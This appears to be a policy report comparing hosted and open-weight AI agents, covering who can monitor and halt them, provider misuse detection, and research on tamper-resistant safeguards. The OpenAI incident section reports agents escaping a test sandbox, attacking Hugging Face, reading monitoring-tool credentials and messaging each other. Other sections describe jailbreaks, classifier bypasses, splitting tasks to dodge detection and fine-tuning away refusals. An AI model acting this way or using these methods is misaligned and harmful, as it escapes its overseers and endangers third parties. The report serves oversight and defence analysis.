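Forecasters disagree about whether the gap will widen or narrow. Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that the gap is shrinking drastically and stands at three to six months. He links this to the growing share of progress that comes from further training after a model's release. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the company AiEnsured, went further, telling NDTV in July 2026 that "soon there won't be a gap at all". He was extrapolating from a fall from ten months to four. Extrapolating in the same way from the halving reported by Cloutier and colleagues would give a catch-up time of about two and a half months in the next era. Neither projection accounts for the time followers need to understand an advance and train on it before they can copy it.

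Ho wrote in April 2026 that the gap between US and Chinese AI was unlikely to narrow much over the next two to three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production in China. He was much less certain about the longer term. He also quoted Tang Jie, whom he describes as the head of Z.ai, as saying that the gap may be widening. After Kimi K3 appeared in July, however, Lambert thought the gap had shrunk from between six and nine months to perhaps three to five, and that people should raise their estimate of the chance that China takes the lead. He still expected US companies to make the best models, because they can raise more money.

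The later evidence favours Ho's view. In October, Epoch AI still measured a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The November rule restricts rented computing, which Ho had named as one way for Chinese companies to keep up. Triolo told VOA in December that 2027 would be "a critical year" for showing whether domestic chips can sustain long training runs. If those chips can't, the gap in 2027 will depend much more on whether a developer outside China is willing to publish a flagship model.

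## Who can watch and stop an agent, on a service and on private hardware?

The provider of a hosted model can read the record of an agent's work each time the agent calls the model, and can refuse to continue or close the account. When the operator runs the model instead, some of these controls disappear and the operator takes over the rest. Other parties, such as the police and the websites that the agent contacts, have roughly the same powers in both cases.

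### One request through a hosted service

Suppose the agent from the billing example has fixed the date bug. The programmer now asks it to search the billing program for security flaws and prove each one by writing code that exploits it. This is normal defensive work, but a thief with a stolen copy of the program could send the same request. The harness passes the request to a closed model on the developer's service.

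The harness attaches an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. The provider knows the account's email address, payment details and network address, but the key doesn't show who is using it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian-speaking attacker with stolen keys ran one of them, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026), a Hong Kong news report.

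The service also checks the account's rate limit, the number of requests or tokens the account may use in a given time. This restricts how many agents one account can run at once, whatever they are doing. The account holder has also agreed to usage terms, which give the provider a contractual right to act on a request later, though they don't block it.

Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, then check requests and replies for signs of misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company's cybersecurity classifiers block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones that could serve either attack or defence, and, as a safety margin, some that are probably harmless. Fable 5 launched with a wider margin than any earlier Claude model. Anthropic gives searching for vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, so the classifiers would probably block the programmer's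 request. The service would then notify the programmer and pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. If the classifiers let the request through, Fable 5 might still refuse it because of its training.

The service then stores the exchange in a log. Logging does not affect the request, but it lets the provider search for patterns across days and accounts, which are the only sign of some misuse. Unwire.hk reports that Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI of sending nearly 300,000 requests to Claude through 5,380 fake accounts in ten days. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, which no practical rate limit would catch.

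If the provider suspends the account, the agent stops at its next pass because the harness gets no further replies. Commands the harness has already started may keep running, and so may any program the agent has finished and installed. The provider can also change the model or its classifiers for all customers at once, or withdraw the model.

### The same request on private hardware

Now suppose the programmer has switched the harness to GLM-5.3-Flash, running on two workstation cards in the office. The harness assembles the same text and sends it to that machine. No company checks an account, and the only usage terms are those in the model's licence. No classifier screens the request unless the programmer has installed one, and the only rate limit is the speed of the cards. The serving program may keep a log, which the programmer can read, alter or delete, but nobody can compare it with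 other users' requests.

Anyone who controls the machine can stop the agent by ending the process. If Z.ai publishes a safer version of the model, the programmer can ignore it, and Z.ai cannot withdraw the copy already in the office. Hosting companies can still monitor and ban their customers, but a banned customer can run the same weights on another host or at home.

In this example nothing leaves the building, so no outsider learns that the request existed. That changes if the programmer rents the servers or if the agent uses the internet. A cloud company knows who rents its machines and can switch them off, for example after a complaint from somebody the agent attacked. Payment firms can refuse to process the rent, but they see only the amount and the parties, and they can't use this power against somebody who owns the hardware.

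Websites and other online services can require a login, limit requests from one address or revoke a stolen password. A service's operator sees only what the agent does on that service, and may not be able to tell it from a person. Network operators can see which addresses a machine contacts and how much data it sends, though encryption usually hides the content. They can also disconnect the machine. Police can seize it, but first they have to find out whose it is.

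The table shows who holds each control in the five arrangements from the beginning of the report.

| Control | Developer's own service | Third-party host | Rented cloud servers | Organisation's own servers | Workstation or laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking who the user is | Developer | Host | Cloud company, for the renter only | Organisation, for its staff | Nobody |
| Usage terms | Developer's | Host's and the model's licence | Cloud company's and the licence | Organisation's rules and the licence | The licence |
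| Classifiers on requests and replies | Developer | Host, if it runs any | Operator, if it installs any | Organisation, if it installs any | User, if they install any |
| Logs of prompts and replies | Developer, and the operator through the harness | Host, and the operator through the harness | Operator | Organisation | User |
| Pattern detection across accounts | Developer | Host, among its own customers | Cloud company, from billing and traffic data only | Organisation, among its staff | Nobody |
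| Rate limits | Developer | Host | Cloud company, through the number of machines it rents out | Organisation | Only the speed of the machine |
| Suspending access to the model | Developer | Host, but the customer can go elsewhere | Operator, or the cloud company by switching off the machines | Organisation | User |
| Updating the model or its safeguards | Developer | Host | Operator | Organisation | User |
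| Withdrawing the model from everyone | Developer | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Tool permissions in the harness | Operator | Operator | Operator | Organisation | User |
| Refusing payment | Payment firms | Payment firms | Payment firms | No continuing payment for the model | No continuing payment for the model |
| Blocking the agent at a website or service | The site's owner | The site's owner | The site's owner | The site's owner | The site's owner |
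| Disconnecting the machine that runs the harness | Network operator | Network operator | Cloud company or network operator | Network operator | Network operator |
| Criminal investigation | Police, with the developer's records | Police, with the host's records | Police, with the cloud company's account records | Police, with the organisation's records | Police, with whatever is on the machine |

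### How Anthropic detected an espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation that was using Claude Code to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers built a framework that divided each intrusion into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave these to separate Claude agents. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Each job looked legitimate by itself, but the attack went on for so long that Anthropic detected it.

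Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, closed accounts as it identified them, and informed the authorities and some of the targets. It later extended its detection methods and improved its cyber classifiers.

Closing the accounts cut the attackers off from Claude, which Anthropic estimates did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. The attackers could still have continued with an open-weight model, so how much a ban hinders attackers depends partly on how much worse the best model that no provider can cut off is. That difference has been only a few months of progress.

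Anthropic detected the operation too late to prevent a handful of successful intrusions. Most of the account also relies on Anthropic's own statements, and nobody outside the company can tell how many similar operations it missed. But its investigators could read the attackers' instructions and use them to identify the targets. If the group had run a model on its own servers, each targeted organisation would have had to discover the intrusion for itself.

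Anthropic has since argued that providers will keep gaining information that even governments lack about real threats (quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). The company benefits from this argument, but the case supports it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Any government that can give a provider orders can also make it stop a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a letter ordering it to deny foreign nationals access to both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

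Anthropic could identify accounts well enough to bill them but could not reliably check nationality in real time, so all users lost access. Its other models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the government's concern. The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that such a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier releases.

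Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Both models returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Every Fable 5 user got the new classifier at once, which also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

The order had no equivalent effect on open-weight models. Anthropic reports that all the other models it tested on the same vulnerabilities could produce the exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot's open-weight series. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding. If the finding is right, though, the government removed one source of an ability that people could still get from a model on their own machines.

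In June, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Dawn adds that OpenAI agreed to let the government approve each customer. Such vetting is more selective than a worldwide shutdown, but it means an operator needs approval from both a company and a state to get access.

### What providers miss

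Attackers can hide their purpose by dividing up the work. In a case from Yemen that unwire.hk describes, a group used Claude to write guidance and flight-control software for missiles. The group gave different models different roles and split the work across separate conversations, so that no single prompt revealed the whole programme. Anthropic's safeguards blocked some of the requests and missed others. Anthropic saw no evidence that the group had built a working weapon, and a test launch of a guided rocket seems to have failed.

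A provider also sees only its own traffic. If an attacker plans an operation with one company's model and carries it out with another's, each company sees only part of the operation. Moving one of those parts to a self-hosted model hides that part from both companies.

Account bans work slowly against someone who can keep opening accounts. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. If all the accounts were active on the peak day, each averaged about one exchange every 100 seconds, no more than a busy coding agent might.

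Even a complete record doesn't always reveal intent. Over 30 days, Anthropic identified about 35 biological research efforts that could contribute to weapons. Some of the users had evaded its regional blocks and disguised their purpose. The people in its published cases were working scientists, and Anthropic could not be sure that any of them meant harm, according to Scripps News. A provider then has to decide whether to cut off or keep helping a laboratory that may be legitimate or dangerous, often without knowing what the laboratory is permitted to do.

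### Late detection and a halt at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on its own systems when agents escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. The agents were looking for solutions to ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws. OpenAI was both the provider and the operator, and it had switched off many of the safeguards it uses for customers. The incident is therefore weak evidence about ordinary hosted agents, but good evidence of how well a company can watch agents it runs itself.

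OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent leave messages for others on a shared server and agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 5 July, after the agents had made the server unavailable, OpenAI took it offline and removed their credentials. The company restarted its cyber evaluations two days later.

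The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day, more than three weeks after the June alert. By then Hugging Face had already caught and contained the attack and reported it to the police, without knowing whose agents were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

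OpenAI could probably have monitored its evaluations better. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes software that reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts and alerts staff to dangerous plans. The software wasn't running on the evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made this estimate after improving the software with knowledge of the incident.

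Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could act in ways that Hugging Face could not. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym and initially cut off outbound network access for all workloads in the affected environment. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models and locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference with the research model and models derived from it. Although all the copies were in-house, it took until 29 July, nine days after the first measures, to find and shut down the last version from the same family.

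If criminals had run the same agents on their own servers, Hugging Face could still have closed the security holes and replaced its passwords. But nobody could have locked away the weights, and the attackers could have tried again using what they had learned.

Faster detection doesn't guarantee a faster halt. After the July incident, OpenAI announced that when one of its most severe alerts fires, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 20 September, another agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the state's complaint, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours. No court has tested the allegation.

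The same lawsuit raises doubts about how much the public learns. OpenAI allegedly told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly reported 27 incidents. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about the rest. Not every loss of control is a successful attack, and companies may count incidents differently. But outsiders who judge a provider's oversight from published cases see only the cases the provider chose to publish.

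### The cost to privacy

Providers need to keep customers' data to find slow or scattered misuse. A classifier needs a request only while the service is handling it, but an investigator can't connect 50 harmless-looking jobs from different days without a stored record of each one.

Many business customers don't want such a record to exist, because a thief might steal it or a court might order the provider to hand it over. Some providers offer zero-retention contracts, under which they delete prompts and replies after the service answers. Classifiers and account limits still work, but detection across accounts becomes much weaker, since the provider may have only billing data and whatever its classifiers flagged at the time. Anthropic would have had trouble reconstructing the 2025 espionage campaign under those conditions.

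Anthropic chose more oversight and less privacy for Fable 5. It requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can study attempts to bypass the safeguards, and it acknowledges that this policy hurts it with customers. A law firm that has promised its clients that no outside company will store their documents could not send those documents to Fable 5. It would have to use another model, and a self-hosted one would avoid the problem.

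Customers also have to trust the provider about where their data goes. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of sending requests from users of its chatbot, Kimi, to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as Kimi's. It makes a similar accusation against DeepSeek. According to unwire.hk, the data exposed in this way included working login details for a body connected with Russia's defence ministry. Someone who ran Kimi's published weights on their own machine would not have faced this risk.

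### What an operator gains

An operator who uses a hosted model can log every request, reply and tool call, because they all pass through the harness. Self-hosting also gives the operator access to what happens between a request and its reply.

The most useful addition is probably the full reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working through a problem before it answers. Closed services often show customers only a summary, partly to prevent rivals from training on the full trace. Anthropic says Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning as normal text. An open-weight model produces the trace on the operator's own machine, so the operator can store all of it or have another program check it as it appears.

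The July incident shows why access to an agent's reasoning trace is useful. One of OpenAI's agents wrote in its trace that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked password, then added, "This is arguably unauthorized." In its later review, OpenAI found that monitors reading such traces were very effective at flagging what the agents had done. However, a trace is not a complete account of how a model reaches a decision, and a model may act badly without writing anything suspicious first.

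An operator with the weights can also inspect a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers train small programs called probes to recognise patterns in these numbers, such as those that tend to appear when a model produces a false statement. A customer of a hosted service normally receives only the finished text. Some of the work of AISI's model transparency team requires access to weights. Few companies employ people who can inspect activations, so for most operators this is more a possibility than a working control.

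A fixed version is easier to use because an operator can test an agent on a hundred typical jobs, approve it, and know that the same weights will be running next month. A company that had built an agent on Fable 5 lost access to the model for 19 days in June. The model came back with stricter classifiers, so the company would have needed to test its agent again. But a fixed version also keeps its flaws. If somebody discovers a new way to manipulate the model, no provider will install a defence overnight.

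Self-hosting also lets an operator work with data that it could not safely send to an outside service. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face used a self-hosted open-weight model to analyse the July attack, so the stolen passwords in its logs never left its systems.

### Who watches the operator?

These advantages improve oversight when a competent organisation watches agents that its own staff use. A bank knows which customers an agent should deal with and which payments it may make. An outside provider would struggle to tell whether the bank had approved a payment to a new supplier. The bank can also discipline the employee responsible, correct the agent's permissions and keep the evidence as long as it likes.

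This depends on the bank using its access. In July, OpenAI had complete control of its research model, a security team, and software for reading the model's reasoning, but it hadn't connected that software to the evaluations. Its staff also judged that an early alert didn't require a halt. Most self-hosters have fewer experts than OpenAI, though their agents are usually less capable and have easier tasks.

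The monitoring system also has to be out of the agent's reach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during the incident, OpenAI's agents were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. If a company keeps its only logs on the machine where the agent works, the agent could alter or delete them. The company needs a separate copy that the agent cannot change, and someone other than the agent's user who reads the alerts and has the authority to stop the agent.

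Someone running an agent alone on a laptop usually has none of this separation. If they leave the agent working overnight, nobody is watching until morning, although tight permissions in the harness can still limit the damage. With a hosted model, the provider's automatic checks would at least be running, even if with little information about what the person wants.

When the operator is the threat, complete logs and readable reasoning help only the operator. An independent consultant in Bamako, Mali, used Claude as his engineering team to build the surveillance platform Lakana 360. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks and bypasses the court orders that the law requires for some of the records, according to unwire.hk. Anthropic believes the account holder had links to Mali's state security agency. Anthropic closed the account, which ended Claude's help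 with development, but the finished platform runs on local models and kept working.

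## Do a model's built-in safeguards survive a download?

A downloaded model refuses the same requests as the original, because its weights are identical. The person who downloaded it can then change those weights, and AISI wrote in July 2026 that no current approach guarantees safety. Developers can make the change slower and more expensive, mainly by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Leaving out data works better for facts about viruses than for the general skills that make an agent useful.

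### Which safeguards come with the weights

Refusals are a model-level safeguard. Late in training, the developer gives the model harmful requests paired with suitable refusals and adjusts the weights until a refusal is the most probable reply. The refusals are encoded in the same weights as the model's grammar and chemistry, so every copy of the model has them.

A hosted model's classifiers, monitoring and account bans are system-level safeguards. They run on the provider's machines and are not part of the download. AISI points out that they require control over access to the model, so nobody can apply them to every copy once the weights are public.

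Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, whether to adapt it to a company's documents or to remove its refusals. AISI calls refusal training "often easily reversible" for people with access to the weights. Someone with the skill to reverse it can then share the altered model with thousands of people who lack that skill. CAISI describes its safeguard tests as a lower bound on misuse, because they measure only what people can get out of a model by prompting it.

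Owners can also weaken the safeguards by accident. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which further training on harmless text weakened a model's safeguards, and reports the same effect in its own experiments. A company that fine-tunes a model on its invoices should therefore test again whether the model refuses harmful requests.

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards of open-weight models "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. That is roughly true against a determined attacker, but most people run a model without altering it. If an employee asks the company's unaltered model for help with something dangerous, a refusal may be the only thing that stops them.

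The safeguards of closed models also fail. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that researchers at Far.ai, a nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two such models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and a universal one works on many different requests. A provider can block a jailbreak for all its customers at once, as Anthropic did with the bypass of Fable 5.

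### How models behave before anyone alters them

CAISI sent 30 requests for help with hacking to GLM-5.2, each in a single message with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage. The model refused most of them. It still refused most of them when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The jailbreak also tended to make the model's replies less detailed, and so less useful to an attacker.

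The result was very different on ten exploit-development tasks from ExploitBench. Each task allowed up to 300 turns, and GLM-5.2 never refused to continue.

GLM-5.2 also answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the US models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI scored the replies for compliance and detail but not for correctness, so the result doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 could help somebody make a weapon.

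Some of the difference between GLM-5.2 and the US models may come from classifiers rather than training. For these tests, CAISI used the US models as the public gets them, with system-level safeguards on, and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without any. This fairly compares what a user faces in each case, but it doesn't show whose refusal training is better. CAISI also warns that GLM-5.2 might give different results on Z.ai's service.

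Other leading open-weight models were little more likely to refuse hacking tasks. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's narrow cyber tasks, but too inconsistently to affect the testing much.

The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (biology that can serve both medicine and weapons), according to The Next Web, citing TechCrunch. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. The GLM-5.2 result seems to conflict with CAISI's finding that the model refuses most malicious requests, probably because the two tested different things. CAISI asked thirty questions with an openly malicious purpose, while hacking benchmarks normally present a technical problem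 without stating a purpose. If that explains the difference, whether GLM-5.2 refuses depends largely on whether the user reveals a malicious purpose.

### Why a long technical task is harder to refuse

Each of CAISI's thirty questions contained a request and the reason for it. In an ExploitBench task, the model receives a faulty version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It reads a function, compiles a test program, runs it and studies the crash. A programmer repairing the engine would take many of the same steps, and the work doesn't become harmful at any single turn. To refuse at turn 150, the model would have to work out the purpose of the whole job from a record of mostly code and error messages.

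The ten tasks also came from a research benchmark, so a refusal would have blocked legitimate work. They don't show whether GLM-5.2 would spend 300 turns helping somebody who admitted to planning a theft. To find out, an evaluator would have to combine a long task with an openly criminal purpose.

Stricter refusals hinder defenders. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated the July attack on its systems, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable wrongly flagged its analysis as an attempted exploit and blocked it. This was another reason to use an open-weight model, besides keeping the stolen passwords in-house. Providers of hosted models can deal with this problem by giving approved customers a less restricted version, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot, because everyone downloads the same file and the model cannot verify who is using it. If the developer trains the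 model to refuse ambiguous work, honest security teams lose a tool, while an attacker can train the refusals away.

Published safety scores mostly measure how models respond to single requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that tests models on harmful and harmless requests of the same type. Refusing harmful requests counts for more than answering harmless ones, but a model must do both to get a top score. Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models locally, without classifiers, and tests closed models through their developers' own services. This is useful for choosing between the two, but the index doesn't yet cover malicious tool calls, so a good score is weak evidence about how a model behaves as an agent.

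### Training that tries to make refusals last

Ordinary refusal training is easy to undo because it changes a model's answers much more than its underlying knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that compares fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model. Further training can remove the wrapper quickly because it doesn't have to teach the model the dangerous material again.

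Tamper-resistant training tries to build safeguards deeper into a model. Two related methods work on the model's activations. In circuit breaking, the developer trains the model to keep its activations unchanged on harmless examples and to move them away from their original pattern on harmful ones, so that it can no longer process the dangerous content properly. In latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the activations in ways that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway.

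These methods make a model harder to misuse by prompting, but they have resisted deliberate retraining only briefly. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the published attempts and found that further training consistently undid the safeguards within several hundred steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of text. Another method, TAR, was designed to resist tampering, but in earlier tests it also held up poorly against retraining and made models less fluent.

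### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. Their experiment had four stages:

1. They chose a target that was safe to study. This was a body of facts about viruses and laboratory techniques that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. A public multiple-choice test, WMDP-Bio, measures how much of it a model knows.
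2. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which came to 8.4% of the main training set.
3. In the strict version of the filter, the researchers removed everything the program had flagged. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase of training and kept the harmless ones. This reduced the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5%.
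4. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data, using 550 billion tokens for each.

Always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio would score 46%, compared with 25% for guessing at random among the four options. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance.

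Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, common sense and reading. However, the strict filter removed about one document in twelve, and the researchers accept that this may have effects that standard benchmarks don't detect.

They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subject. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times as long as models protected by the best earlier methods. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, whereas circuit breaking quickly failed under the same training.

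Running 10,000 steps takes little computing power in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anybody who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 by its creators' estimate, and dangerous material should be harder to collect than a harmless substitute. That argument is reasonable for biological weapons but weaker for hacking, where a lot of instructive code is already public.

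### Why filtering fails when the agent can look things up

A filtered model can still use facts it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in each prompt. The filtered models answered well because filtering had removed particular facts from their training without harming their ability to read. An agent with a search tool or a folder of papers has this kind of help on every task.

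Circuit breaking did prevent the models from using the supplied text, so the two methods cover each other's weaknesses up to a point. The experiments of O'Brien and colleagues gave these results:

| Safeguard | After further training on the filtered subject | With the answer in the prompt | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | Fails early | Holds | Fails |
| Data filtering | Holds for 10,000 steps | Fails | Fails |
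| Both safeguards | Holds, perhaps slightly better than filtering alone | Holds | Fails |

The researchers also tried to teach the models false biology, hoping that false information would be harder to correct than missing information. The attempt failed and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subject.

O'Brien and colleagues partially defend filtering by arguing that if a search tool can find the dangerous text, a person could use the same tool directly, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a long project in which an agent might find fifty papers, resolve the contradictions between them and suggest what to try next.

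It is also uncertain how well the result applies to the models people now use as agents. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment, which were not trained as assistants and were tested only on multiple-choice questions. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from related ones.

### Why filtering suits knowledge better than skill

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering training data works for precise facts but not for tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to obey bad requests, because a model can show these without any rare knowledge. Knowledge of how to make a particular virus more contagious, by contrast, comes from a small number of documents, and few people need it. Other researchers have filtered training data for toxic and generally harmful text, with worse results. Some of the filtered models were easier to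 jailbreak than unfiltered ones.

The skills of an agent are even less suited to filtering. A model learns to plan long jobs, run commands and recover from errors by practicing on a huge variety of tasks, and these skills are useful for both legitimate work and crime. Without them, the model would not be worth releasing. Hacking is an intermediate case. A developer could leave collections of working attacks out of the training data, but a model that can find a memory error in order to fix it has already learned much of what it needs to exploit one.

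Filtering could probably make agents less dangerous in a few fields, such as biology, where they would need specialist knowledge as well as general competence. It protects much less against fraud or break-ins.

### Testing the worst case before release

A developer cannot stop people from altering an open-weight model, but it can make such changes itself before release and measure how dangerous the result is. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call the approach malicious fine-tuning. They trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at creating biological threats, with a web browser so it could look up what it didn't know, and at solving hacking puzzles in an agentic coding environment.

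OpenAI considered two questions in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the first being whether an attacker could raise the larger model to "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, as defined in OpenAI's own risk policy. The company's safety advisory group concluded that the model did not reach that level even with OpenAI's best training methods. Wallace and colleagues add that the altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was also below the High level.

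OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. The question makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equal one is already available. But it is a weak general rule, because every release raises the baseline against which the next is judged. If ten models in a row each improved on the last by 5%, all ten might pass, and the final one would be 63% better than the starting point.

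The method has other limits. OpenAI judged its own product against its own thresholds, and the results contributed to its decision to publish. The test measured what people could do with the model in August 2025. Better harnesses and training methods will later make the same weights more capable, and OpenAI will not be able to withdraw them.

Later tests of open-weight models have not always covered this worst case. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the weights came out and did not test a version without model-level safeguards. This probably made little difference for hacking, because GLM-5.2 refused none of the exploit tasks. In biology, a copy with those safeguards removed would presumably answer more questions than the version CAISI tested.

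Z.ai said it would use the two-week delay before releasing GLM-5.3's weights to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Stronger refusals would help against casual misuse. But unless Z.ai or its testing partners also tried to remove the safeguards, the tests could not show what an attacker could do with the downloaded model.

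### What open-weight developers publish about safety

Open-weight developers differ widely in what they disclose. OpenAI published its reasoning and its tests of deliberately altered models. Z.ai published coding results for GLM-5.2, but CAISI notes that it reported no results for hacking ability, resistance to agent hijacking or safeguards. The Next Web reports that Z.ai also published no safety framework for the model, which would state the risks it tests for and the results that would stop a release. Z.ai did not answer TechCrunch's questions.

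*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that two months later, Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench. Publishing them was an improvement because defenders could see what attacks the model might make possible. But the scores measure how well the model attacks software, not when it refuses to.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical paper for a family of open models unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, reports a more complete set of safety tests. The developers tested six model sizes, from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, on 88 sets of safety questions in English, scoring more than 16,000 replies for each model. They also ran K2-Horizon as an agent on 311 tasks in isolated browser, coding and file environments. Some tasks were openly malicious, some contained planted instructions, and some escalated over several rounds. Others were harmless,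 to check that the agent still did useful work. For comparison, the developers ran GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash through the agentic tests.

The developers chose the tests, and another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, graded the chat replies, so an outside evaluator might reach different conclusions. But tests like these check for the weakness CAISI found in GLM-5.2, which refuses harmful questions but carries out long technical tasks without objection. An operator who plans to run a model unaltered would learn more from such tests than from a refusal rate on questions.

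## What harm have self-hosted agents done, and what could they do?

In 2026, attackers used agents built on open-weight models to break into hundreds of organisations. In most of these cases, it isn't publicly known whether the attackers ran the model themselves or bought access from a host. There is less evidence about harm from outsiders taking over someone else's agent, or from agents acting against their own operators' wishes.

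### Attacks that used open-weight models

The largest recorded campaign breached its first organisation on 31 August 2026. An attacker, probably Russian-speaking, used several hundred agents to develop and carry out attacks on PaperCut, a program that schools and companies use to manage their printers. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 breached organisations in 48 countries, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026). The agents used a DeepSeek model in OpenAI's Codex harness. At one point they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

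The agents got into many networks, but they obtained domain administrator rights, which give control of a whole network, at only 12 of the 395 organisations. Clubic's French report *Assisté par des centaines d’agents IA* explains that the attacker still set the goals and decided how to use each break-in, and that nothing happened in several breached networks for days because he gave no instructions.

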